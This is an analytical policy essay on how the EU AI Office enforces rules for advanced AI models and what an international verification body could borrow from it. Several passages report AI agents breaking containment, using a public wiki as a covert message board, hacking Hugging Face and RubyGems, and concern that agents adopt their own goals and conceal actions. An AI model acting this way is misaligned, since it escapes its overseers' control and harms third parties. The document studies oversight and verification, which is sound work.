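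When the EU vets experts for model evaluations, it checks for ties to AI companies but does not require independence from governments. Someone who works for a member state's intelligence service could in principle meet the criteria. A treaty would have to address this, because the inspected state would worry more about an expert's loyalty to a rival government than about past consulting for an AI company.

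The scientific panel would also need a different membership. At least four-fifths of its experts must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else. The American and Chinese governments would be unlikely to accept these proportions in a body that raised alerts about their countries' models. But if two groups of states held 30 places each, either group could block alerts against itself by voting together, because an alert needs 31 votes. A treaty might let a third of the members raise an alert, as the EU already does for the panel's document requests, and accept that some alerts would be unfounded.

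The AI Office evaluates a model when documents leave a question open or a risk needs investigating, so an evaluation usually implies some distrust. A company can accept that, but a government may treat the evaluation as an accusation and refuse it. Routine evaluations would be easier to accept, for example if the verification body picked a few declared models at random each year. The body should also be able to act without first consulting a board of member states, because the state under suspicion would have a seat on it.

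### Proof about one model

The Commission has to name a particular model before it can request access to evaluate it. This suits the EU, where the models that matter most to the regulator are on sale, but it would not help inspectors find an unreported training run.

Even with a declared model, inspectors would want to know whether it is the one that people use. A developer could hand over a cautious version and run a more capable one. Inspectors could look for this by posing as customers, sending requests and comparing the answers with those of the model they had tested. If a fraction f of all requests goes to a different model, the chance that at least one of n random requests reaches it is

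P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If another model answers 1 per cent of requests, inspectors who send 300 requests have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. They must also be able to recognise its answers, which takes statistical comparison because even the same model can answer slightly differently on different chips. The developer must not be able to tell inspectors from ordinary customers.

The method fails if only a military unit or the developer's own researchers use the other model. No outside request reaches it, so f and P are both zero however many requests the inspectors send. Inspectors with access to the hosting infrastructure could look for other models on the same machines, but only on machines that the developer shows them.

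Inspectors cannot confirm a developer's declared training compute by testing the model. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the file contains no reliable count of the training tokens. If a company understated its tokens to stay below the threshold, its weights would have the same size and structure as an honest company's. Inspectors might become suspicious if the model performed much better than its declared compute suggested, but the developer could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had better data or had distilled a larger model.

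An evaluation could therefore confirm the declared test results, but the verification body would need other evidence for the rest of the declaration.

### Why a rival state would refuse full access

Weights are easy to copy and very expensive to produce. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up

2 × 10^11 × 2 bytes = 4 × 10^11 bytes

or 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that obtained the file would have the model without paying for the training, and it could train away the safeguards. It could also study the file for weaknesses in products that the host state's companies, ministries or armed forces use.

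The EU's safeguards are too weak for international inspections. An expert who leaks information may lose the appointment and face legal consequences in Europe. But losing the appointment would matter little to a government that had just acquired a rival's best model, and it could protect its expert from prosecution.

The rule on logging would be even harder to accept. If inspectors can switch off the logs, the host state cannot tell whether they tested the model, copied it or looked for military secrets. But if the logs stay on, the host sees every question, and some questions may themselves be secret, since a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may require knowledge that no government wants to share. A possible compromise is an encrypted log that can be opened only in a dispute and only with two keys, one held by the host and the other by the verification body.

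The host could also keep the model at home and let inspectors test it under supervision. It might load the declared model onto a computer with no network connection in a guarded room. The inspectors would bring their tests, watch them run and leave with a result in an agreed format. They could check the declared results, look for dangerous capabilities and see whether a safeguard worked. If the host's engineers trained the model further on the inspectors' instructions, the inspectors could also find out whether it was able to do tasks it had refused, without taking a copy of the weights.

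The inspectors would still need to confirm that the computer held the right model. The host could include a cryptographic hash of the model in its declaration. A hash is a short number calculated from an entire file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different number. It reveals almost nothing about the weights. Before each test, the inspectors would recalculate the hash and compare it with the declared one, so the host could not substitute a weaker model after learning of the inspection. They would have to use equipment that both sides had examined, because a dishonest host could program its own computer to display the expected number. The check would not detect a host that had declared a weaker model from the beginning.

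Inspectors with restricted access can disprove a claim of safety more easily than they can confirm one. If they get the model to carry out a forbidden attack through an ordinary API, they have shown that its developer's report is wrong without needing the weights. If the model doesn't carry out the attack, they can't tell whether better access would have changed the result. An honest state that protects its weights therefore makes its honesty harder to prove, and it would have to decide how much that proof matters.

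## What have the first months of enforcement shown?

The AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks after its powers began, and more in the autumn. As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, formal proceedings against a provider, or a fine.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

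Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the Commission's questions that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Her main concern was how developers of the most advanced models stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Annex XI's minimum list for technical documentation covers neither protection against theft nor monitoring of use, so the standard documentation might not have contained the answers.

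The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year by then, and Euractiv had already found that many developers had published either no summary or one with little detail.

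Reports differ on what these companies had to answer. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters article published by Dunya News, says more than 30 companies received questions about safety first and copyright later. Euractiv's version is probably more accurate, because it appeared in the week of the requests and a Commission spokesman also described safety and copyright as separate strands.

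Some leading developers may have received no security questions in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission did not name the recipients, although she later confirmed that they included Chinese companies. In mid-September it had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

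A company that ignores a request does not face a fine immediately. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and can then fine the company if it ignores that too. "Simple" in the title probably refers to the first request. Cornelißen gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From the September warning to December

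On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Four days later, when a journalist asked about the agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

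The warning had no legal effect. To withdraw a model, the Commission would have to use Article 93, usually after a structured dialogue with the provider. Cornelißen considers the warning new because the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). The panel then contributed questions for information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments. That inquiry has also raised doubts about the Act's reach.

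Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the new questions required the companies to list every case in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

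Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, but the requests are the only formal step the Commission has confirmed. On 23 November, the AI Office briefed the panel on its "first enforcement actions". The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no evaluation, proceedings or fine. Neither does the Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, which covers a discussion among member states five days earlier.

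A fine within four months would have been unusual. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, but the early cases under that law produced no fines in the first year. The Commission may still have years to impose a fine for what happened this summer. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year time limit, up to a total of ten years.

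### Staff and experts

The published figures on the regulator's capacity count different groups of people:

| Figure | Who it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | All staff of the AI Office | Before August 2026 |
| More than 40 | Staff of its AI safety unit, included in the 140 | Before August 2026 |
| 36 | Staff of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models | Late July 2026 |
| 60 | Outside experts on the scientific panel | Appointed June 2026 |
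| 1 | Lead scientific adviser, who supports testing and evaluation | In post by early December 2026 |
| At least 160 | Recommended staff for supervising general-purpose models | By 2030 |

The first two figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figure of 36 comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* and may describe the same unit at a different date or using a different counting method.

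Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended the target of 160 staff. The fair comparison is with the staff who supervise general-purpose models, not with the whole AI Office. If those were only the roughly 36 to 40 people in the safety unit, the Office would need about four times as many to meet the target. The gap may be smaller, because other units could handle the work on copyright and documentation.

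Prović counted about 33 models above the compute threshold in July 2025, so a unit of 36 would have roughly one person per model. That person would have to read the Model Report and its updates, follow incidents and prepare any evaluation. The number of models has probably grown since then. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

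The 60 experts on the scientific panel add knowledge but few working hours. Most have university jobs, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Their expertise includes the security of AI companies and the measurement of compute, which an international body would also need. But in late November, five months after their appointment, they were still defining the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

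The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The Commission has not described this as an Article 92 evaluation.

### Whistleblowers, complaints and downstream companies

The AI Office also opened three channels through which other people can tell it about a provider. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains who can use them:

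- Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach in the areas that the AI Office alone supervises.
- A downstream company, meaning one that builds on a provider's model, can report shortcomings in the provider's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.
- People who work with a provider can report possible breaches securely and in confidence through a whistleblower tool.

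A downstream company may discover that a model behaves differently from its documentation because its own product stops working, but it is unlikely to know about a model that the provider has never released. An employee of the provider might know about that model, an incident that managers decided not to report, or a test that the provider repeated until it got a better result.

The Commission has not attributed any of its announced requests to a tip, so it is too early to say how well the channels work. The whistleblower tool is limited because most of the leading developers are outside Europe. The AI Office can keep an engineer's name secret, but if an employer in California or Hangzhou finds out anyway, the engineer depends mainly on American or Chinese law for protection.

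Reports from whistleblowers and downstream companies would be useful to an international body because they cost little and can reveal things that no declaration mentions. Wasil and colleagues include whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden training runs. But a whistleblower would be in much greater danger if the run belonged to a government, which could treat the report as espionage. Downstream companies could do little to expose a secret state project because it would have no commercial customers.

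### How much cooperation did the AI Office obtain?

A small regulator arguably achieved a lot in its first four months. It sent questions to more than 30 companies within weeks, and by 9 October Virkkunen was assessing responses. OpenAI reported an incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supplied documents before receiving the October requests. In the months before August, by contrast, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web.

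Some of this cooperation began before the Commission could compel it. Mätzler remembers the period before August, when the informal dialogues with leading developers began, as "very cooperative". The new powers may have made companies more willing to continue, but the record can't show how they would have behaved without those powers. The companies that did not publish a training-data summary or answer informal questions are better evidence that a voluntary approach has limits. If they comply now, outsiders will be able to see that the formal requests made a difference.

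The same events can also be read less favourably, as evidence that the AI Office still depends on what providers choose to tell it. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office may have been better informed. OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to a Euractiv headline that does not give the date.

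The timing of OpenAI's other report is also unclear. Cornelißen cites The Next Web as reporting that OpenAI's leadership knew about the use of the Austrian wiki weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Regnier would not say when the Commission received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay". On the day of Regnier's warning, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service.

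The October questions show the problem most clearly. The AI Office asked each company for a complete list of containment breaches because it had no list of its own. If a company reported four breaches and left out a fifth, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer, but only after learning of the fifth from an employee, a victim or the company's internal records. A model evaluation would probably not reveal the missing breach, because Article 92 provides access to a model and its source code, not to those records.

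The favourable account is right that the AI Office can quickly get answers from at least some of the most important developers, and the Office has also rejected voluntary documents that it found inadequate. But the sceptical account is right that those answers may be unreliable, because the Office has not yet shown in public that it can detect a false one. A first evaluation that confirmed or contradicted what a company had written about its model would be much stronger evidence than another round of requests.

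Christoph suggested in May that the Office could ask every company that had signed the Code to show how it was keeping its commitments, which would have given the Office a common baseline. Instead, the Office questioned the companies with visible gaps on copyright and spared some leading developers because they were in informal dialogue with it. This saved scarce staff time, but the Office may have learned most of what it knows about some of the largest developers from conversations whose content is not public, so other regulators cannot learn much from them.

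### A body with more members and less authority

A large body can move quickly if it only has to assess public information. The UN General Assembly's 40-member scientific panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) says the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

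The UN panel is an advisory body and cannot compel a company to answer questions. It could explain the incident that OpenAI had disclosed, but the AI Office could demand to know whether there had been others. Learning about undisclosed incidents matters more to a verification body than explaining disclosed ones, so its founding treaty would have to give it the right to demand answers. Its staff should be able to send routine questions and run routine evaluations without first consulting the member states.

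If companies cooperated in 2026 mostly to stay on good terms with a regulator that can fine them, a body without that power should expect slower and less detailed replies. It would have to check more answers itself, which would require more technical staff per declared model than the AI Office has. A smaller budget would be reasonable only if the body limited itself to publishing assessments, as the UN panel does.

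An international body would also compete with the EU for experts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU's. The European Commission lists two Americans and one Chinese national among the EU panel's 60 members. A body that had to satisfy the US and Chinese governments would want many more experts from both countries, where the leading developers also recruit.

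Relying on national authorities for staff and information would not solve the problem quickly. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point under the Act. An international body that waited for every party to set up a competent authority could spend its first years with no one to answer its questions in some of the countries it was supposed to check.

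## How much of the regulator's power depends on the European market?

The AI Office can question a company in California or Hangzhou because that company wants customers in Europe. The Act's penalties make sales there less profitable or stop them. An international body could copy the Act's provisions, but it would have no market of its own to restrict.

### How the Act binds a foreign company

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers a foreign provider once its model is on the Union market, even if the model is free. Another clause covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the Union, but it does not mention models. A developer that blocked European users from its model would therefore probably escape Chapter V, even if someone elsewhere used the model to attack European computers. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic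 risk caused by AI models* treats this question as unsettled.

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. The provider must let the AI Office deal with the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This gives the Office someone within reach of European courts who must supply documents on a reasoned request. Providers of free open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The arrangement works less well when a provider won't cooperate, because a representative who suspects the provider of a breach must resign, which alerts the Office but leaves it with nobody in Europe to ask.

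If the Commission finds a problem, it can act under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what it may request:

- compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and the authorised representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if a model evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The regulator can fine a provider that refuses a request to withdraw a model. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, withdrawal means switching it off for European customers. Withdrawal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

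In its July implementing regulation, the European Commission added a faster procedure for emergencies. Before opening proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if a first look at the evidence suggests a breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. A provider might argue in court that the Commission cannot create this power in an implementing regulation based on articles about evaluations and fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

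The European Commission's *Article 101* page bases the 3 per cent ceiling on turnover in the preceding financial year. The alternative ceiling of €15 million matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of the following:

- broke a relevant rule of the Act
- ignored a request for information or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
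- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- denied the Commission access for a model evaluation

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code of Practice. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally accumulate until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

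### What a company would lose by leaving

For a provider with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The provider can avoid future fines by leaving the EU. In a simple model, it stays as long as

m × R > C + p × F

where R is its yearly sales in the EU, m is the share of those sales left after the cost of serving the customers, C is the yearly cost of complying with the Act, p is the chance of a fine in a given year, and F is the size of the fine.

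Suppose the provider earns 15 per cent of its turnover, or $7.5 billion a year, in the EU and keeps 40 per cent of that, or $3 billion, after costs. If it has a 10 per cent chance each year of receiving the maximum fine, the expected fine is $150 million a year. The provider would then accept compliance costs of up to $2.85 billion a year before it was better off leaving. If the EU accounted for only 2 per cent of turnover, the European business would earn $400 million a year, and the most the provider would accept would fall to $250 million.

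These market shares and margins are invented, but the model shows why a larger fine does not always give a regulator more power. If the maximum fine were 10 per cent of turnover, or $5 billion, the expected fine would be $500 million a year. The provider with the small European business would then leave even if compliance cost nothing.

A provider forced to take all its models off the European market would lose the same earnings as if it had left voluntarily, so this threat is no worse than leaving. Leaving does not cancel liability for past conduct. The Commission can still impose a fine years later and then has five years to collect it, but it would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Leaving could also cost the provider more than its European earnings, since multinational customers may prefer a supplier that can serve all their offices.

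The imagined agreement requires only reporting and testing, which would probably cost a large developer far less than $2.85 billion a year. A limit on training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, could threaten the whole $50 billion business, and a company would probably leave the European market rather than accept it. Control over access to that market therefore gives the regulator considerable power to obtain information from developers, but much less power to restrain them.

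For a programme that sells nothing in Europe, R is zero, so the pressure it will bear is also zero. A military laboratory, for example, loses no revenue by ignoring the Commission. The €15 million figure does not apply either, because a laboratory that has placed no model on the market has not broken the rules for providers.

### The Mythos negotiations

In the spring of 2026 the Commission tried to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was not offering to the European public. Anthropic had announced the model in April and restricted it because it could find and exploit software flaws. A programme called Project Glasswing gave access to selected organisations, mostly large American companies, so they could fix their systems before attackers obtained similar tools.

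Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview although it cannot compel developers to provide access. CMS reports that Mythos Preview was the only model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The AI Office had no access to Anthropic's most advanced cybersecurity model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by 11 May. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered its own specialised cybersecurity model to the AI Office, European governments and businesses. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said that from August Anthropic would have to accept her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants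 European Commission access to new model*). A Commission spokesman promised that the Commission would then secure access if it needed it.

Schaefer gives two possible explanations for the delay, which may both be true. The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. Law also called the AI Office an "unknown quantity" compared with the British institute.

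Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg Law, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely, according to Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

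Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access days later, when the United States restricted Anthropic's newest models. It is unclear whether ENISA had begun using Mythos by then. The EU got access to the newer Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

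The episode is a poor test of the Commission's formal powers, which did not exist until August. Even with those powers, the Commission might have had no authority over a model that Anthropic had not placed on the EU market, partly because the Act exempts research and development before release. The British institute's access suggests that technical reputation and good relations can matter more than legal authority when a developer is free to choose its testers.

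It is also unclear why Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos in September. The Commission's powers had begun less than six weeks earlier, so Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a formal demand. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and the United States had lifted its restrictions at the end of June.

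### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

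*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal basis. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

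Rozenshtein finds the legal argument strongest for a model's weights and much weaker for remote use, because remote customers never receive the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, sued the government over the order.

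The reasons for the order remain disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports other theories, including anger that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

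On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of trusted organisations, all of them American according to Chatham House. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that the accompanying letter also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use the model. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

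### Host state and market regulator

| | US order, June 2026 | Commission's powers under Chapter V |
|---|---|---|
| Time to comply | 90 minutes | A deadline set by the Commission; interim measures in urgent cases |
| Reasons given to the company | No details in the letter | Preliminary findings and access to the evidence before a fine |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals in law, everyone in practice | Customers in the EU |
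| What the company can do | Negotiate or sue | Negotiate, sue or leave the market |

The last row matters most because Anthropic could stop selling in France fairly quickly, but probably could not move its staff and computers out of the United States within a year. A host state also controls police, visas and the electricity supply. It may not need a formal order. Chatham House reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

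The host state can also block the market regulator. If the Commission had already had its powers in June and had demanded access to Mythos 5 for its evaluators, Anthropic would have had to break the American order or risk a European fine, because most of the evaluators would be foreign nationals under American law. The Commission would probably not have fined Anthropic, because fines must be proportionate and it is hard to call a company negligent for obeying its own government. The order as worded would also have kept out British testers, despite their good relations with Anthropic.

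A treaty could require each party to license inspectors in advance, so that a new export order would not apply to them. A government could still deny them access, but that would visibly break the agreement.

Using this power also has disadvantages for the host state. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the order made the strategy behind the government's AI export programme look irrelevant. Foreign customers will hesitate to depend on a model that may disappear within hours. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. The risk of losing foreign customers therefore restrains the host state somewhat, but it did not stop the government from acting first in June.

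The order stopped people from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from training another, and Chatham House argues that restrictions immediately before release do not slow the most advanced development. A host state could regulate the training itself, since the people and data centres are on its territory. The host state is therefore much more useful to a verification body than a distant market regulator is, but also much more dangerous if it has something to hide.

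### The Brussels effect

European rules can spread without the host state's help. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making several, and other governments copy the rules. If it worked for AI safety, much of the world could benefit from Chapter V without a treaty.

Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* calls the evidence so far of the Act's influence outside Europe "mixed". The clearest example among developers is Anthropic's decision to add a hidden statistical mark to its models' text worldwide, which the company linked to the Act. The law firm suspects that computing costs may also have played a part, because running separate versions of a model for different regions is expensive. The marking also falls under the Act's transparency rules, not Chapter V. Among governments, South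 Korea has passed a law with similar risk tiers and Brazil has proposed one.

Some duties under Chapter V should extend easily beyond Europe. A company that protects a model's weights from theft protects them for customers everywhere, and a test for dangerous capabilities need not be repeated for each country. Release decisions are easier to separate by country, because a company can sell a model elsewhere while it waits for European approval.

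The law firm expects that compliance costs could delay or prevent some European releases. Developers have held back European releases before, though not always because of the AI Act. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, mainly because of uncertainty over data protection law. Security concerns and American policy explain late access to Mythos better than European rules do.

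Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, the EU's preferred way of complying with the AI Act, and xAI signed only one chapter. The Act still binds both companies, so their refusals do not show that they would give up European customers. The law firm Slaughter and May questions how much protection signing offers, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

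Pressure from Washington is a more serious obstacle. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose chip export restrictions and additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. Under such a threat, the EU must weigh a fine for one developer against damage to unrelated industries. A company with its own government's support can also hold out longer than the earlier model suggests.

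Slaughter and May raises the possibility that the Act will end up "downstream" of frameworks set elsewhere. The American government has a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, and the British institute already tests them. If a developer's most important tests happen there, the EU may receive the results of decisions it had little part in. An international body would have the same problem unless the main host states agreed to involve it before release.

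Models with downloadable weights weaken the Brussels effect further. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but anyone could still download the weights. CEPS proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute such files, including GitHub and Hugging Face. This could slow the spread of a dangerous model among ordinary users, but CEPS acknowledges that copies travel through many other channels. Platforms also wouldn't know about a model that its developer had never released.

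### Could a group of states replace this leverage?

States without a market as large as the EU's could act together. If the EU and several partners each required a developer to submit to the same inspections, the developer could avoid the inspections only by giving up all of those markets. In the earlier example, partners that together bought as much as the EU would double the earnings at stake, from $3 billion to $6 billion a year. The group might also put pressure on governments by making trade conditional on the certification of their national regulators.

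The states that signed the September call for international control of advanced AI would be a natural starting point, but without Britain, Japan and India the group would lack several large markets. Members would also need to stay in the group while the United States offered some of them better terms. Chatham House points out that most countries depend on American technology and that US allies compete for access to the strongest models. A member could leave in return for that access, which would give the developer one fewer market to lose.

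Pooling markets gives regulators no leverage over a programme that sells nothing. Such a programme must still obtain chips, however, and a few companies control their production. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Governments could put pressure on even a secret laboratory with no customers by allowing chip deliveries only to buyers who declare where they will install the chips and accept inspections.

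Chip controls would be easier to use against China than against the United States. Many of the leading chips are American designs, and the US government already has export controls and experience in using them. To withhold production from American buyers, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to confront an ally that both depend on for security and that supplies components to ASML. A coalition without the United States would therefore probably hesitate to use the leverage it has in theory. If the United States led the coalition, the other members would have little means of restraining it.

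The leverage also weakens once the chips have arrived. A state with 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could carry out the imagined agreement's run of 3 × 10^26 operations in

3 × 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 87 days. Refusing to sell it another chip would not interrupt that run. Over several years the refusal would matter more, as the chips wore out or fell behind newer ones, but China also makes its own. The condition would therefore have to apply at the time of sale, together with a register that recorded where the chips went.

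Cloud services, which rent out computing power, would allow a faster response, because cloud companies can cut off a customer during a training run as well as check for a notification before granting access. But the largest are American, so in most cases the US government would again make the decision. A government or developer with its own data centre would not need them.

Access to advanced models could be a further incentive. In June, G7 members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most capable models. If membership required countries to open their own laboratories to inspection, those that import AI would have a good reason to accept. The United States and China would have much less to gain, because their developers already build the models that other countries want.

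## Does the regime reach models that are never sold?

The imagined agreement requires states to report large training runs, and a developer finishes a run before anyone can buy the model. The developer might then use the model only within its own organisation, either temporarily or permanently, which researchers call internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

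Internal deployment matters most when a company uses AI to build better AI. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, has made training those models more efficient. A company that used its best model in this way could develop models far more capable than any that regulators see on the market. If an agreement covered only models on sale, a party could comply fully while its developers worked with much stronger models in private.

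The AI Act does not mention internal deployment, so lawyers have to infer whether it applies from clauses about products. California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models.

### Pistillo's four readings of Article 2(1)

Article 2(1) lists the companies and activities the Act covers. Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four phrases in it that could include a company's use of its own AI system:

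- **Putting a system into service.** The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gave an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin might meet it.
- **Placing a system on the market.** The Act requires a commercial activity, which EU guidance interprets broadly, so use in the developer's own business might count.
- **Deploying a system in the Union.** A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, which could describe the developer's Dublin office.
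- **Using a system's output in the Union.** The agent could run in California, and the Act might still apply if staff in Dublin used its research results.

Pistillo doubts the second reading, because it would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

All four readings require some connection with Europe. Even if the EU's court accepted all of them, the Act would not apply to a developer in Hangzhou whose staff and data centres are all in China and who sends no results to Europe.

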